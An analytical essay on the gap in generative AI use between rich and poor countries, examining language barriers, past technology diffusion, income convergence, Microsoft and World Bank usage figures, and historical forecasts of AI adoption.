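Language is a nearly new obstacle to adoption. A tractor works the same in any language, but a language model learns from text, and nearly half of the text on the web is in English. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this imbalance reduces AI use in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*.

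They sorted languages by how much text exists online. English, French and Mandarin count as high-resource, Hindi and Arabic as mid-resource, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, including Chichewa, as low-resource. They then labelled each country by its dominant language. Their measure of AI use is Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people who use it.

In 2025 that share was 9.9% in low-resource-language countries and 21.3% elsewhere. The low-resource-language countries are also poorer. A regression that controls for GDP per head, access to electricity, internet access and the age of the population, and gives more weight to comparison countries that resemble them, reduces the gap to 2.1 percentage points. Language therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the raw difference, and the controls account for most of the rest.

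Misra and colleagues' main result is that language lowers the share of users by about 20%. They divide the 2.1-percentage-point gap by the current share of 10%. As a fraction of the 12.1% they would expect without the language handicap, the gap is 17%.

The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 38%. Two of the three other methods tried gave intervals that just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group carries about as much information as 21 countries would. The estimate for 2024 is smaller, at 14%, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

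The country labels are also rough. The method looks for one dominant language, so it counts the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Chad and Mali as high-resource countries because of French, and South Sudan because of English. The Gambia and Liberia are also labelled high-resource, which brings the total to six of today's 25 low-income economies. Togo, which left the low-income group in July 2026, has the same label. Indonesia counts as low-resource even though the paper lists Indonesian as a mid-resource language. Errors like these usually shrink an estimate, since they put countries with a language disadvantage into the comparison group. But the regression doesn't control for literacy or schooling, and if those are lower in low-resource-language countries at the same income, the estimate attributes some of their effect to language.

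Language probably does reduce AI use, but much less than being poor and offline does. It is also the one obstacle here that AI companies could remove from abroad. A model with better Amharic reaches Ethiopians who are online as soon as the company releases it, without new power lines. Misra and colleagues found no sign that the gap narrowed between 2024 and 2025, though one year is too short to tell.

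### Phones and the internet since 2000

The mobile phone is the standard example of poor countries skipping a stage of technology. Low-income countries had fewer than one mobile subscription per 100 people in 2000 and roughly 60 by the early 2020s, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Most of these countries had never had more than one or two fixed telephone lines per 100 people, and most never will.

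Rich countries have more than forty times the income of poor countries but only a little over twice as many mobile subscriptions per head. Relative to income, poor countries have far more mobile phones than you would expect from their history with the telephone. Subscriptions overstate ownership, because many people carry SIM cards from two networks to get cheaper calls, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

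Poor countries hold many more phone subscriptions than their income predicts, but use only about as much data as it predicts. The ITU's *Measuring Digital Development: Facts and Figures 2025* puts internet use at 94% of people in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones, and reports that users in high-income countries generate nearly eight times as much mobile data as users in low-income countries. With about four times the share of people online and nearly eight times the data per user, high-income countries use roughly thirty times as much mobile data per resident, which is not very far from the gap in income. This estimate leaves out fixed broadband, which would widen the gap in data use.

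Connection quality differs too. In 2025, 5G networks reached about 74% of people in Europe and 12% in Africa, according to WIPO. Mobile money, Africa's big success of this period, didn't need better networks because services such as Kenya's M-Pesa let people send money through text menus on even the most basic phones.

Cirera and colleagues looked for the same kind of leap among firms. They had no long histories, so they used large firms as a stand-in for early adopters and small firms for late adopters. Small firms are almost as likely as large ones to use mobile phones, which fits a leap. Brookings' *Leapfrogging is rare* reports that hardly any other technology shows this pattern. In clothing design and in how shops choose and display their goods, small firms lag further behind as the methods become more advanced. Firms mostly move up one step at a time, because each step teaches them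 what they need for the next.

The World Intellectual Property Report 2026 is more optimistic, and states that the gap in intensity of use first widened and is now narrowing. The evidence for this in the background study by Fink and colleagues comes from mobile networks, for which their figures measure only coverage. For technologies with data on actual use, they estimate average intensity at 43% of the level in advanced economies for mobile phones, 44% for the internet and 50% for personal computers, which is some improvement on the 28% for fixed telephones. These estimates may be too low, because the historical database behind them largely ends in the early 2000s, before most of the mobile phone boom. The gap in access to networks has probably narrowed a lot, and the gap in what people do with them much less.

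### Did incomes catch up?

If technology gaps were closing across the board, poor countries should also have been catching up in income, and for a while they were. Economists in the 1990s found no general tendency for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) repeated the test with 25 more years of data, comparing each country's starting income with its growth over the following decade. The income gap between poor and rich countries widened by about 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995, but shrank by about 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015. At that later pace, half the gap would close in roughly a century.

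In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021), Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian reached a similar result with several sources of income data. They date the shift toward convergence to the mid-1990s and attribute it mostly to faster growth in developing countries. Kremer, Willis and You attribute more of it to slower growth in the richest countries. Both teams agree that the catch-up was slow.

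Not everyone accepted this. Paul Johnson and Chris Papageorgiou (2020) had concluded from fifty years of data that developing countries as a group had made no progress in closing the gap. Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina, replying to Kremer, Willis and You, argued that the regressions should allow each country its own long-run income level, set by factors such as its institutions and geography. With that adjustment, they found little sign of a change around 2000.

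Acemoglu and Molina's objection matters a lot for explaining the catch-up, and for crediting it to better policies, as Kremer and colleagues tentatively did. It matters less here because this section is about the raw gap, such as whether Mali is approaching France, while Acemoglu and Molina's version measures whether Mali is approaching its own long-run level.

Growth since then is a bigger problem for the optimists. The World Bank's *The Great Reversal* (2024) covers the 75 countries that qualify for the Bank's cheapest loans. Between 2020 and 2024, income per person grew more slowly in half of them than in rich economies, the largest share this century. The World Bank projects that Sub-Saharan Africa's economy will grow 4.3% in 2026. The region's population is growing by about 2.5% a year, so income per person there is rising little faster than in the rich world.

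Even in the good years, low-income countries did not gain the most. Patel and colleagues found that middle-income countries have grown fastest since the mid-1980s. But today's list of low-income countries understates how much poor countries have progressed, because those that catch up drop off it. The World Bank counted 63 low-income countries in 2000 and counts 25 now. India, Indonesia and Bangladesh are among those that have left.

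Neither team measured how intensively people use technology, so their income data can't settle that question. Still, the catch-up in income faded after 2015 even as phones and mobile internet kept spreading, which gives some reason to doubt that phones will close the income gap.

### Which gaps closed

In mobile phone subscriptions, network coverage and mobile money, poor countries came close to rich ones or did much better than their incomes would predict. In each case a company or a government paid for the expensive part, and the user needed only a cheap device and very little training. A phone call was as good in Niamey as in Paris, and a household could benefit without reorganising anything.

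The gap in use did not close for computers, the internet, farm machinery and business software. Most of these are worth buying only with complementary inputs, such as reliable power, trained staff, enough customers and a manager willing to change how the work is done. Several also save labour, which is worth less where wages are low. Kenny and Yang find that consumer technologies converge strongly and production technologies only partly, which fits this division well.

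The internet belongs to both groups, because phone messaging spread much as calls did, while online sales, stock control and planning stayed mostly with larger firms. AI is likely to divide in a similar way, because a free chatbot requires about as much of its user as a messaging app does, while an agent that runs part of a business requires most of what business software does.

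## How large is the AI gap today, and does it lie in the number of users or in what each does?

The size of the AI gap between rich and poor countries depends on the measure. According to Microsoft, the share of working-age people who use AI is a little less than twice as high in the Global North as in the Global South. World Bank figures on visits to ChatGPT imply that people in high-income economies visit it, on average, nearly a hundred times as often as people in low-income economies.

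In the World Bank figures, the gap between the richest and poorest countries comes entirely from the number of users. ChatGPT users in low-income economies visit it more often than users anywhere else. But they are a tiny and unusual group, and the figures leave out the deepest kinds of use.

### How many people use AI

In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to a Turkish account of Microsoft's September report (Küstür, 2026, *Yapay zekâ kullanımı yüzde 18,8'e çıktı*).

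Microsoft calculates these shares from its own usage data, adjusting for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Juan Lavista Ferres, the company's chief data scientist, said on its podcast Tools and Weapons that the adjustments for internet access and for phones versus computers make countries comparable.

These estimates also involve a lot of guesswork where few people own computers, because the data cover only computer owners. Suppose a country has 100 working-age people, 23 of them are online, and 5 of those 23 have a computer. If 2 of the 5 use AI, and people with only a phone use it at the same rate, the country has about 9 users. If people with only a phone use it at half that rate, the country has between 5 and 6.

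Low-income economies have only about 12% of the South's people, so they barely affect its average rate of AI use. If AI use in all of them doubled from 5% to 10%, that average would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. Microsoft gives no average for low-income economies as a group, but its *AI Diffusion Report* puts some of the least developed countries below 10%.

*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank paper by Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), compares AI use across country income groups. It uses data from Semrush, a company that estimates website traffic from large panels of web users, tracking codes and server logs. The paper covers the 60 most visited AI tools, and ChatGPT had 77% of their traffic. In April 2025, 24.3% of internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7%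 in low-income countries, which had about 0.7 million users in total.

The two sources give similar figures for rich countries but very different ones for the rest. Microsoft estimates that 22.9% of people in the North and 13.1% in the South used AI in the first half of 2025. Since about 90% of people in the North and 66% in the South are online, that is roughly 25% of internet users in the North and 20% in the South. The World Bank's figure for middle-income countries is about 5%.

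China accounts for part of the difference. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, which has about half of all internet users in upper-middle-income countries. Excluding China would raise that group's share from 5.8% to about 11%. Microsoft counts users of any generative AI product, including the Chinese chatbots. It also counts them over a longer period than the single month the World Bank uses, which brings in more occasional users.

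The World Bank's method has other gaps that probably matter more in poor countries. Semrush captures only some use of phone apps, and most internet users in low-income economies connect by phone. It also misses AI built into other services, such as an assistant inside a messaging app. Someone in Kampala who uses a VPN, which hides the user's location, may be counted in another country.

The figure for low-income economies omits DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions, partly because Chinese companies such as Huawei promote it there. But worldwide, DeepSeek's site had only 7% as many visits as ChatGPT's in April 2025. Even if that ratio were four times as high in low-income economies, counting DeepSeek would raise their figure by only about a quarter.

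The true share in low-income economies is probably between the two sources' estimates. If 5% of working-age people in a typical low-income country used AI, around a fifth of those online would be users, almost the same share as in rich countries. That seems too high for places where fewer than one person in twenty has basic digital skills. The World Bank's 0.7% is probably too low, but the true share would have to be more than thirty times higher to match that of rich countries.

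Surveys don't settle how large the AI gap is. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, compares a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month with another report's figure of 8.7%. The two figures have different denominators, which explains some of the difference. But even if only a third of Kenyan adults were online, 97.5% of them would be 32% of all adults, nearly four times the lower figure. People who answer online surveys tend to be heavy internet users, so 97.5% is probably much too high for everyone else.

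### Splitting the gap into breadth and depth

ChatGPT visits per resident equal the share of people who are online, times the share of those who use ChatGPT, times the number of visits each user makes. Liu and colleagues give the last two figures, and the ITU gives the first.

| April 2025 | High-income | Low-income | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People online (2025) | 94% | 23% | 4.1 |
| ChatGPT users among people online | 24.3% | 0.68% | 36 |
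| Visits per user per month | 8.0 | 12.4 | 0.65 |
| Visits per 100 residents per month | 183 | 1.9 | 95 |

The first two rows, internet access and the choice to use ChatGPT once online, measure breadth, and together they make a 146-fold gap. The third row, visits per user, measures depth and shrinks the gap to 95-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where the parts add up to 100%, internet access accounts for 31% of the 95-fold gap, the choice to use ChatGPT once online for 79%, and visits per user for minus 10%.

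The largest part of the gap is among people who are already online. If low-income economies had the same share of people online as rich ones, and 0.68% of internet users still used ChatGPT, visits per resident would rise only fourfold. If instead the people now online used ChatGPT as internet users in lower-middle-income economies do, with 4.7% of them using it and 8.2 visits per user, visits would rise more than fourfold with no new connections.

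Users in low-income countries also stay longer. Liu and colleagues put their average visit at over 20 minutes, compared with a little over 15 in high-income countries and around 14 in middle-income ones. That works out to roughly four hours a month per user in low-income countries and two in high-income ones. Per resident, the total is about 23 seconds a month in low-income countries and 27 minutes in high-income ones. Some of the extra time per visit may be spent waiting for slow connections.

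This calculation measures depth of use only by chat on a website. It misses firms that connect a model to their own software and agents that do tasks such as rewriting a program, because neither visits the site. Liu and colleagues say that their data exclude this kind of use and that it is growing fast.

How much that matters depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a typical user in a rich country makes 8 visits a month and asks 5 questions each time, at 400 tokens a question, for a total of 16,000 tokens. If one user in a hundred also runs an agent job of 2 million tokens, the average per user more than doubles. If each of those users runs ten such jobs, the average rises to more than 13 times its original level. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small group of heavy agent users could open a large gap in depth of use while visit counts hardly changed.

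For ordinary chat, the gap is clearly all in the number of users. For AI use as a whole, including agents and business software, differences in how much each user does could account for a good part of the gap. There is no way yet to say how much, because no one has published figures for total tokens per user across income groups.

### Why users in poor countries look so keen

Liu and colleagues offer three explanations for the heavy use in low-income economies. The first is selection. Using ChatGPT there takes money, an internet connection and usually some English, so most users are students, freelancers and professionals with a strong reason to use it, while the average in rich countries includes millions who use it only once or twice a month. The second is substitution, since a chatbot is worth more to someone who has no tutor, textbook or lawyer. The third is proxy use, where one person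 asks questions for others who can't.

If substitution is the main explanation, new users will probably use AI as much as current users do. If the main explanation is selection, average use per user will fall as more ordinary people join. Proxy use would mean that the figures understate how many people use AI and overstate how much each person uses it.

Comparing the same top share of internet users in each group of countries removes much of the selection effect. In low-income countries, 0.68% of internet users use ChatGPT, and they average 12.4 visits a month. In rich countries, the 0.68% of internet users who use ChatGPT most are the top 2.8% of its users. They would average 12.4 visits if they made only 4.3% of all ChatGPT visits from rich countries, but heavy users of almost any service account for a far larger share. If they made 15% of visits, for example, they would average 43 a month.

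The same test works for lower-middle-income countries, where users make 8.2 visits a month, slightly more than in rich ones. They are 4.7% of internet users there, about the same share as the keenest fifth of ChatGPT users make up in rich countries. That fifth would average as few as 8.2 visits only if it used ChatGPT hardly more than other rich-country users. So there is almost certainly a gap in depth between similar people, despite the similar averages. This assumes that the people who get online and find ChatGPT in a poor country are the ones who would use it most. Some will simply be the richest, but as a group they are surely keener than average.

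Growth over time gives weaker evidence. Between April 2024 and April 2025, the share of internet users on ChatGPT rose by 161% in low-income countries, and visits per user rose by 42%. If early adopters used ChatGPT much more than newcomers, the newcomers should have pulled that average down. But visits per user rose everywhere, and by 56% in high-income countries, so newcomers may have held down the increase in low-income countries.

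Selection has a much stronger effect on OpenAI's figures for reasoning tokens per Plus subscriber. The figures differ threefold between countries, with Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam at the top. None of these is a low-income economy, but all are far poorer than the countries where most subscribers live.

An invented example shows how this can happen even when people in both countries have the same demand for AI. Two countries each have 1,000 internet users. In both, 10 of them would use 100 units of AI a month, 40 would use 50, 150 would use 20 and the other 800 would use 5. In the rich country, everyone who would use at least 20 units subscribes, so there are 200 subscribers who average 30 units each. In the poor country, only the top 10 can justify the price, and they average 100. Use per subscriber is therefore more than three times as deep in the poor country, although subscribers there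 use 1,000 units in total, compared with 6,000 in the rich country.

A year of ChatGPT Plus costs at least a fifth of average income in any low-income economy and under 2% in any high-income one, so price inevitably filters who subscribes. This raises average use per account, and several people sharing one account would raise it further.

OpenAI's ranking shows that some people in Pakistan and Morocco use AI for work as demanding as anyone's, so living in a lower-income country does not in itself prevent deep use by someone with the skills, the internet connection and the money. The ranking does not measure how many such people there are.

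### How much of the gap is income

Part of the gap comes from income alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index that helps measure how much. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal.

Across countries, 1% higher income per head goes with about 0.7% higher use on this index. A country with a tenth of another's income per head would use Claude about a fifth as much per person, which is about twice as much relative to its GDP.

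That pattern doesn't seem to hold for low-income countries. High-income countries have more than forty times their income per head, which at Anthropic's slope of 0.7 would mean a 13-fold gap in use. The gap in ChatGPT visits per resident is 95-fold. Relative to income, low-income countries use ChatGPT less than half as much as high-income ones, while Anthropic's slope implies they would use it about three times as much.

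The gap is most likely larger than the predicted 13-fold because of internet access, which most people in middle-income countries have and most people in low-income countries lack. Per internet user, the gap is 23-fold, which is closer to the prediction but still well above it. Anthropic also leaves out countries with few conversations in its sample, which are disproportionately the poorest, so its slope mainly describes how use falls from rich to middle-income countries.

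The index also draws on a narrower group of users than the other measures. Claude's website had 96 million visits in April 2025, about 2% of ChatGPT's total. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the index will overstate AI use among the general population in countries with many software firms.

A single slope relating AI use to income can be most misleading for middle-income countries. In the World Bank's figures, monthly ChatGPT visits per internet user fall from 1.95 in high-income countries to 0.45 in upper-middle-income, 0.38 in lower-middle-income and 0.08 in low-income countries. The two middle-income groups span incomes from about $1,200 to $14,000 a head, and much of the reason their figures are so close is that China's internet users are counted in the denominator but can't use ChatGPT. Without them, the upper-middle-income figure is nearly 0.9, and visits per user more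 than halve at each step down in income, with the largest proportional drop at the last.

### Whether the gap is widening

Microsoft has described the divide as widening in each of its reports since the second half of 2025. Whether it is widening depends on whether you measure it as the difference between the two shares or as their ratio.

| Share of working-age people using AI | North | South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
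|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the global North and South has widened in percentage points at every measurement, but the ratio between them has hardly changed. Microsoft wrote in its first-quarter report that the North was growing more than twice as fast. That is true in percentage points, since the North gained 2.8 and the South 1.3, but relative to their previous levels the North grew 11% and the South 9%.

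Both calculations are valid, but this early on, a gap that widens in percentage points could result as easily from countries starting late as from their use levelling off at a low level. Rankings by points gained also favour countries that already use AI heavily. The ten countries that gained most in the second half of 2025 were all high-income. The fifteen countries with the fastest percentage growth between the first half of 2025 and March 2026 include Mongolia, Laos and Cambodia, but no African country and no low-income economy.

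The World Bank's data also separate the number of users from how much each one uses AI. Liu and colleagues conclude that use per user is converging between rich and poor countries, and that the widening gap is mostly in who uses ChatGPT at all. Their growth figures for April 2024 to April 2025 are less encouraging.

| Income group | Users as a share of people online | Visits per user | Length of a visit | Total minutes per user |
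|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | +41% | +56% | +133% | 3.6-fold |
| Upper-middle | +38% | +44% | +94% | 2.8-fold |
| Lower-middle | +19% | +41% | +90% | 2.7-fold |
| Low | +161% | +42% | +162% | 3.7-fold |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Visits per user converged because rich countries started lowest and grew faster. In April 2024 their users made 5.2 visits a month, compared with 5.8 in lower-middle-income countries and 8.7 in low-income ones. A year later rich-country users had passed the upper-middle group and almost caught the lower-middle one. If their visits keep growing faster, the gap will probably reopen with rich countries ahead.

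Based on average lengths of use, users in lower-middle-income countries spent an estimated 43 minutes a month on ChatGPT in April 2024, compared with about 33 in high-income countries. By April 2025, the figures were roughly 115 and 120. The lead of high-income countries over lower-middle-income ones in use per internet user grew by about 60% in that year, and around two thirds of the increase came from depth, meaning how much each user uses ChatGPT. Depth accounted for more than 90% of the increase in their lead over upper-middle-income countries.

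So the gap in ChatGPT use between rich and middle-income countries was widening, mainly because of time spent per user if use is measured in time. Between rich and low-income countries, the ratio of minutes per user stayed at two to one, and the ratio of the shares of internet users on ChatGPT fell from 66 to 36. Low-income countries made real gains, but their share rose only from 0.26% to 0.68%, an increase that half a million more users can produce.

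Time spent is an unreliable measure. Liu and colleagues note that visits began to lengthen sharply in mid-2024, with no major new model to explain it, and suggest that ChatGPT and other tools had started adding follow-up prompts that keep people talking. Even if such features reached every country at the same time, they could have lengthened visits more in some than in others. The data are also twenty months old, a long time for a product whose traffic more than doubled in the year they cover.

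Liu and colleagues' regression is the weakest part of their case that rich countries are pulling ahead. They relate each country's growth in ChatGPT traffic to its income and internet access, and find that 1% higher GDP per head goes with 0.62% more growth. But they define growth as the number of visits added per resident. If traffic had doubled in every country, the rich ones would still have added more visits because they started with more, and the regression would still have found a strong link with income. They contrast this result with Google, whose growth depends much less on income, but they measured Google's growth as a percentage, so the two results aren't comparable.

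Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the gap between countries in its index had neither narrowed nor widened over the few months it could compare, which fits the steady ratio in Microsoft's figures. But within the United States, states with low use were gaining on the others fast enough that all of them could reach the same level in 2 to 5 years.

AI use is converging across American states, which suggests that the chatbot itself does little to keep use uneven and that lasting gaps come from the conditions around it. But the states share a language, a legal system, a currency and a reliable power supply, and even in the poorest state most people are online. The US estimate can't be carried over to countries that lack those things.

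### What is known about work

The evidence above is about individuals, mostly using chatbots. Whether firms use AI, and for how much of the working day, matters more for productivity, but low-income economies have almost no data on either.

No published survey appears to measure hours of AI use at work in a low-income economy. The firm survey that covered Burkina Faso and Malawi ended in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the World Bank's 23% figure for India's formal firms comes from a lower-middle-income country with a large software industry. Rich countries have better data. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have repeatedly surveyed Americans about their use of generative AI at work and at home, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a large Danish survey to administrative records, and the US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI.

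Web traffic gives a rough upper limit on the share of working time spent on ChatGPT. If two in five residents of low-income economies work, the 23 seconds of ChatGPT use per resident come to about one minute per worker per month, or 0.01% of a 160-hour month. The same calculation for high-income countries, with half of residents working, gives about 55 minutes, or 0.6%. Both estimates count all time on the site as work, though some of it plainly isn't. Küstür reports that, among people who use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot privately, education and learning make up a larger share of requests in the Global South than elsewhere, so the estimates probably overstate work use by a larger proportion in poor countries than in rich ones.

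The calculation leaves out phone apps, other chatbots and business software, and use has grown a great deal since April 2025. But even if the true figure for low-income economies were fifty times as high, AI would still take up only about 0.5 percent of working time.

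## What does the historical pattern predict for AI?

Earlier technologies took decades to spread, and generative AI has had only four years, so data on its use can't yet show how much poor countries will eventually use it. Earlier technologies offer a starting guess. Comin and Mestieri fitted lines that relate a technology's year of invention to how late it reached countries and how intensively they used it. If those lines hold for AI, a forecast requires only an invention date, and the obvious choice is 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

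### Extending the lines to 2022

Time in these lines is in years since 1820, so 2022 is year 202. Because the lines are straight on a log scale, the last step is to take the exponential.

- Adoption lag outside the West: exp(4.37 − 0.0106 × 202) = 9.3 years
- Adoption lag in the West: exp(3.60 − 0.0076 × 202) = 7.9 years
- Intensity outside the West, relative to the West: exp(−0.60 − 0.0050 × 202) = 0.20
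- The same, if the trend stops in 1983: exp(−0.60 − 0.0050 × 163) = 0.24

The last version follows Comin and Mestieri, whose income simulations stop both trends in 1983 because the newest technology in their data dates from that year. They note that continuing the trends would barely change lags, which are approaching zero anyway, but would widen the gap in intensity between the West and the rest of the world.

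Taken literally, the historical pattern predicts that AI will arrive about 1.4 years later in the average non-Western country than in the West, and that intensity will then settle at 20% to 24% of the Western level. A country with a tenth of Western income has an intensity of about 20% if its use per head is also a tenth of the Western level, so the forecast is roughly that AI use per head will be as unequal as income per head. Judging by visits to ChatGPT, current use in low-income economies is even lower than that.

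The forecast of adoption lags has already failed. Counting from ChatGPT's release, it puts the first productive use of generative AI around 2030 in the West and around 2032 elsewhere, but about 0.7 million people in low-income countries were already using ChatGPT by April 2025. The same trend line also overestimates the lag for the internet, at 11 years in the West and 14 elsewhere, compared with an average estimate of 6 years across all countries.

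Even the 1.4-year difference is uncertain, because Comin and Mestieri give the non-Western slope as 1.06% a year in their table and 1.106% in their text. The second figure reduces the difference to 0.6 years.

The intensity line fits its data much more loosely than the lag line, but the date chosen for generative AI changes its prediction very little. Using 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind most of today's language models, gives 20.5% instead of 20%.

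A better check is how well the line fits the three newest technologies in the data, which are also the most like AI. Comin and Mestieri's published averages include 17 Western countries, and removing them all gives a minimum for the other countries.

| Technology | Intensity outside the West, from the line | From Comin and Mestieri's estimates | Developing economies, from Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
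| Personal computers | 26% | at least 44% | 50% |
| Mobile phones | 26% | at least 38% | 43% |
| Internet | 24% | at least 28% | 44% |
| Generative AI | 20% | n/a | n/a |

All three did better than the line, and two did much better. If AI resembles these technologies more than tractors and harvesters, a reasonable guess is that the average non-Western country will use AI at 30% to 50% of Western intensity. That is still a large gap, but the case that the gap grows with each new invention is weak.

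These figures are not forecasts for individual countries such as Chad or Rwanda. For the internet, the typical country is at about double or half the average. Comin and Mestieri also assume that their 25 technologies represent all the others.

### What four readings can settle

In Microsoft's series, the gap in AI use between the Global North and South grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points in the six months to June 2026. A late start in the South and a lower eventual level of use there would explain this equally well.

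A simple calculation shows how long the two will be hard to tell apart. Suppose use follows a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, which climbs fastest halfway to its ceiling, and use in the North levels off at 70%, about the share Microsoft reports for the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. With the four readings dated to June 2025, December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026, the curve that best fits the North reaches its halfway point in mid-2027.

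The South's readings then fit three different stories:

- **Late start:** the South follows the North's curve 2.1 years behind and reaches the same ceiling.
- **Lower ceiling:** the South moves in step with the North at 57% of its height, and levels off at 40%.
- **Slower climb:** the South has the same ceiling as the North but approaches it about a quarter more slowly.

| June of | North | South, late start | South, slower climb | South, lower ceiling |
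|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 29% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| 2027 | 35% | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 42% | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| 2030 | 53% | 41% | 33% | 30% |
| 2032 | 61% | 52% | 42% | 34% |
| 2035 | 67% | 63% | 54% | 38% |

The late start is off from the South's actual readings by up to 0.7 points, and the other two are off by up to 0.4. That difference is too small to choose between them, because the North's own curve is off from one of its readings by 0.9. There is a slight hint against the late start, which implies that the South rose from 55% to 58% of the North's level over the year, when it actually slipped from 57% to 56%.

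The late-start forecast differs from the other two by about 4 percentage points in mid-2028, which should be enough to detect. A slower climb can't be distinguished from a lower ceiling until about 2031. These dates assume that the North's share levels off at 70%. The late start would become distinguishable about eight months later if the North eventually reaches 100%, and about a year earlier if it stalls at 45%. The Emirates' share rose from 59.4% to 70.1% between the first half of 2025 and March 2026 with no sign of flattening, so 70% may well be too low.

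In the late-start scenario, the gap in percentage points keeps widening until 2028, then begins to close. A widening gap over the next two years would therefore be compatible with full catch-up later.

The late-start projection also requires a lot to change outside AI. It has 63% of the South's working-age people using AI in 2035, but only 66% of people there are online today and, by Microsoft's figures, 48% have basic digital skills. Low-income economies would need even greater changes. On the same curve, a country where 5% of people used AI in June 2026 is about six years behind the North and would reach the North's present 29% in 2032, but only 23% of people in low-income economies are online now. Until internet access grows, chatbot use in these countries has a lower ceiling, whatever AI companies do.

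All of this concerns how many people use AI. The same exercise isn't possible for how deeply they use it, because there is no comparable data series.

### Who forecasts what

Institutions that have written about AI and poor countries mostly fall into three camps, though they rarely put numbers on their forecasts.

**A persistent gap.** If the historical pattern continues, AI will arrive quickly everywhere, but poor countries will use it less because they lack the power, skills, customers and management that make it useful. Microsoft comes closest to this view. It calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history but says its benefits are spreading unevenly, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. It expects the gap to shape who benefits for decades unless there is a focused effort to close it. According to Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), adoption is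 fastest where digital infrastructure is strongest, and nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

Poor countries can grow as fast as rich ones even if a gap in technology use persists. In Comin and Mestieri's simulation, growth rates in the two groups converge by about 2100 once the gap in intensity of use stops widening, but the income gap remains.

In the **catch-up** scenario, AI follows the mobile phone, and poor countries skip stages that rich ones had to go through. The World Bank suggests that AI could deliver a century of development in ten years if governments act quickly, and WIPO claims that the gap in intensity has started to narrow. Signé (2026), in *How to bridge the global AI divide*, is more cautious, arguing for Brookings that there is still an opportunity to make the outcome inclusive. Microsoft argues that DeepSeek removed financial and technical barriers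 by offering a free chatbot and an open model, and that the next wave of users may come from communities that technology has historically reached late.

AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70% of them live in developing countries, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). This is not strong evidence of catch-up, because those countries also have most of the world's people. If they have about four fifths of the working-age population, as the Global South does in Microsoft's data, a person there is a little under 60% as likely to use AI as a person elsewhere. Microsoft's series shows the same gap.

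UNDP warns that unequal readiness for AI could increase inequality between countries. It notes that two people in three use AI in some high-income economies, while the share is close to 5% in many low-income countries. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, was blunter at a press briefing, saying that "AI is heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" (Khaleej Times, 2025). A United Nations panel warned in mid-2026 that the rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026). *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, reaches a similar result for incomes. In its model of the world economy, better preparation in poor countries reduces the income gap between countries but is unlikely to remove it.

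UNDP bases its argument on the Industrial Revolution. It says there was almost no income gap between regions in 1800, and that the industrial powers were far ahead by 1900. Its description of 1800 is too simple, since in Maddison's figures the West was already 1.9 times as rich as the rest in 1820.

The bigger problem with the analogy is that AI arrived in poor countries much faster. In Comin and Mestieri's simulation, half of the nineteenth century's income divergence came from new technologies reaching poor countries decades late, but chatbots reached them within a few years at most. The twentieth century is a better comparison because the gap then grew through differences in how intensively countries used technologies that had already arrived.

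UNDP and Microsoft also mean different things by a growing divide. UNDP mainly forecasts outcomes such as income and skills, while Microsoft measures users. If AI becomes much more valuable each year, a constant gap in use could still produce a growing gap in income, so forecasts of a persistent gap and of a widening one could both come true.

Nearly all of these forecasts depend on a condition, usually that governments act or fail to act, which makes them hard to prove wrong. If the gap closes, UNDP can say that policy worked, and if it doesn't, the World Bank can say that governments were too slow. Schellekens (2025), UNDP's economist, seems aware that forecasts can turn out wrong, and prefaces the argument in *The Next Great Divergence* with Thomas Edison's confident prediction that motion pictures would make books obsolete.

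### Reasons AI might break the pattern

AI needs no new hardware beyond a phone, which explains why it arrived so quickly. This is also the usual reason given for expecting low-income economies to catch up, but the historical record gives little reason to think it will lead them to use AI more intensively.

Railways needed enormous investment, yet Comin and Mestieri estimate that non-Western countries came closer to Western intensity of use with railways than with telephones. The technologies with the widest gaps include steel furnaces, which are expensive, and organ transplants, which need relatively little capital but do need surgeons, blood banks and working hospitals. A cheap device doesn't solve a shortage of things like surgeons and hospitals.

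The second argument is more interesting because it addresses that shortage. Earlier technologies needed skilled people, whereas AI can supply some of the skill. A spreadsheet is of little use to a shopkeeper who doesn't know bookkeeping, but a chatbot can explain bookkeeping or do part of it.

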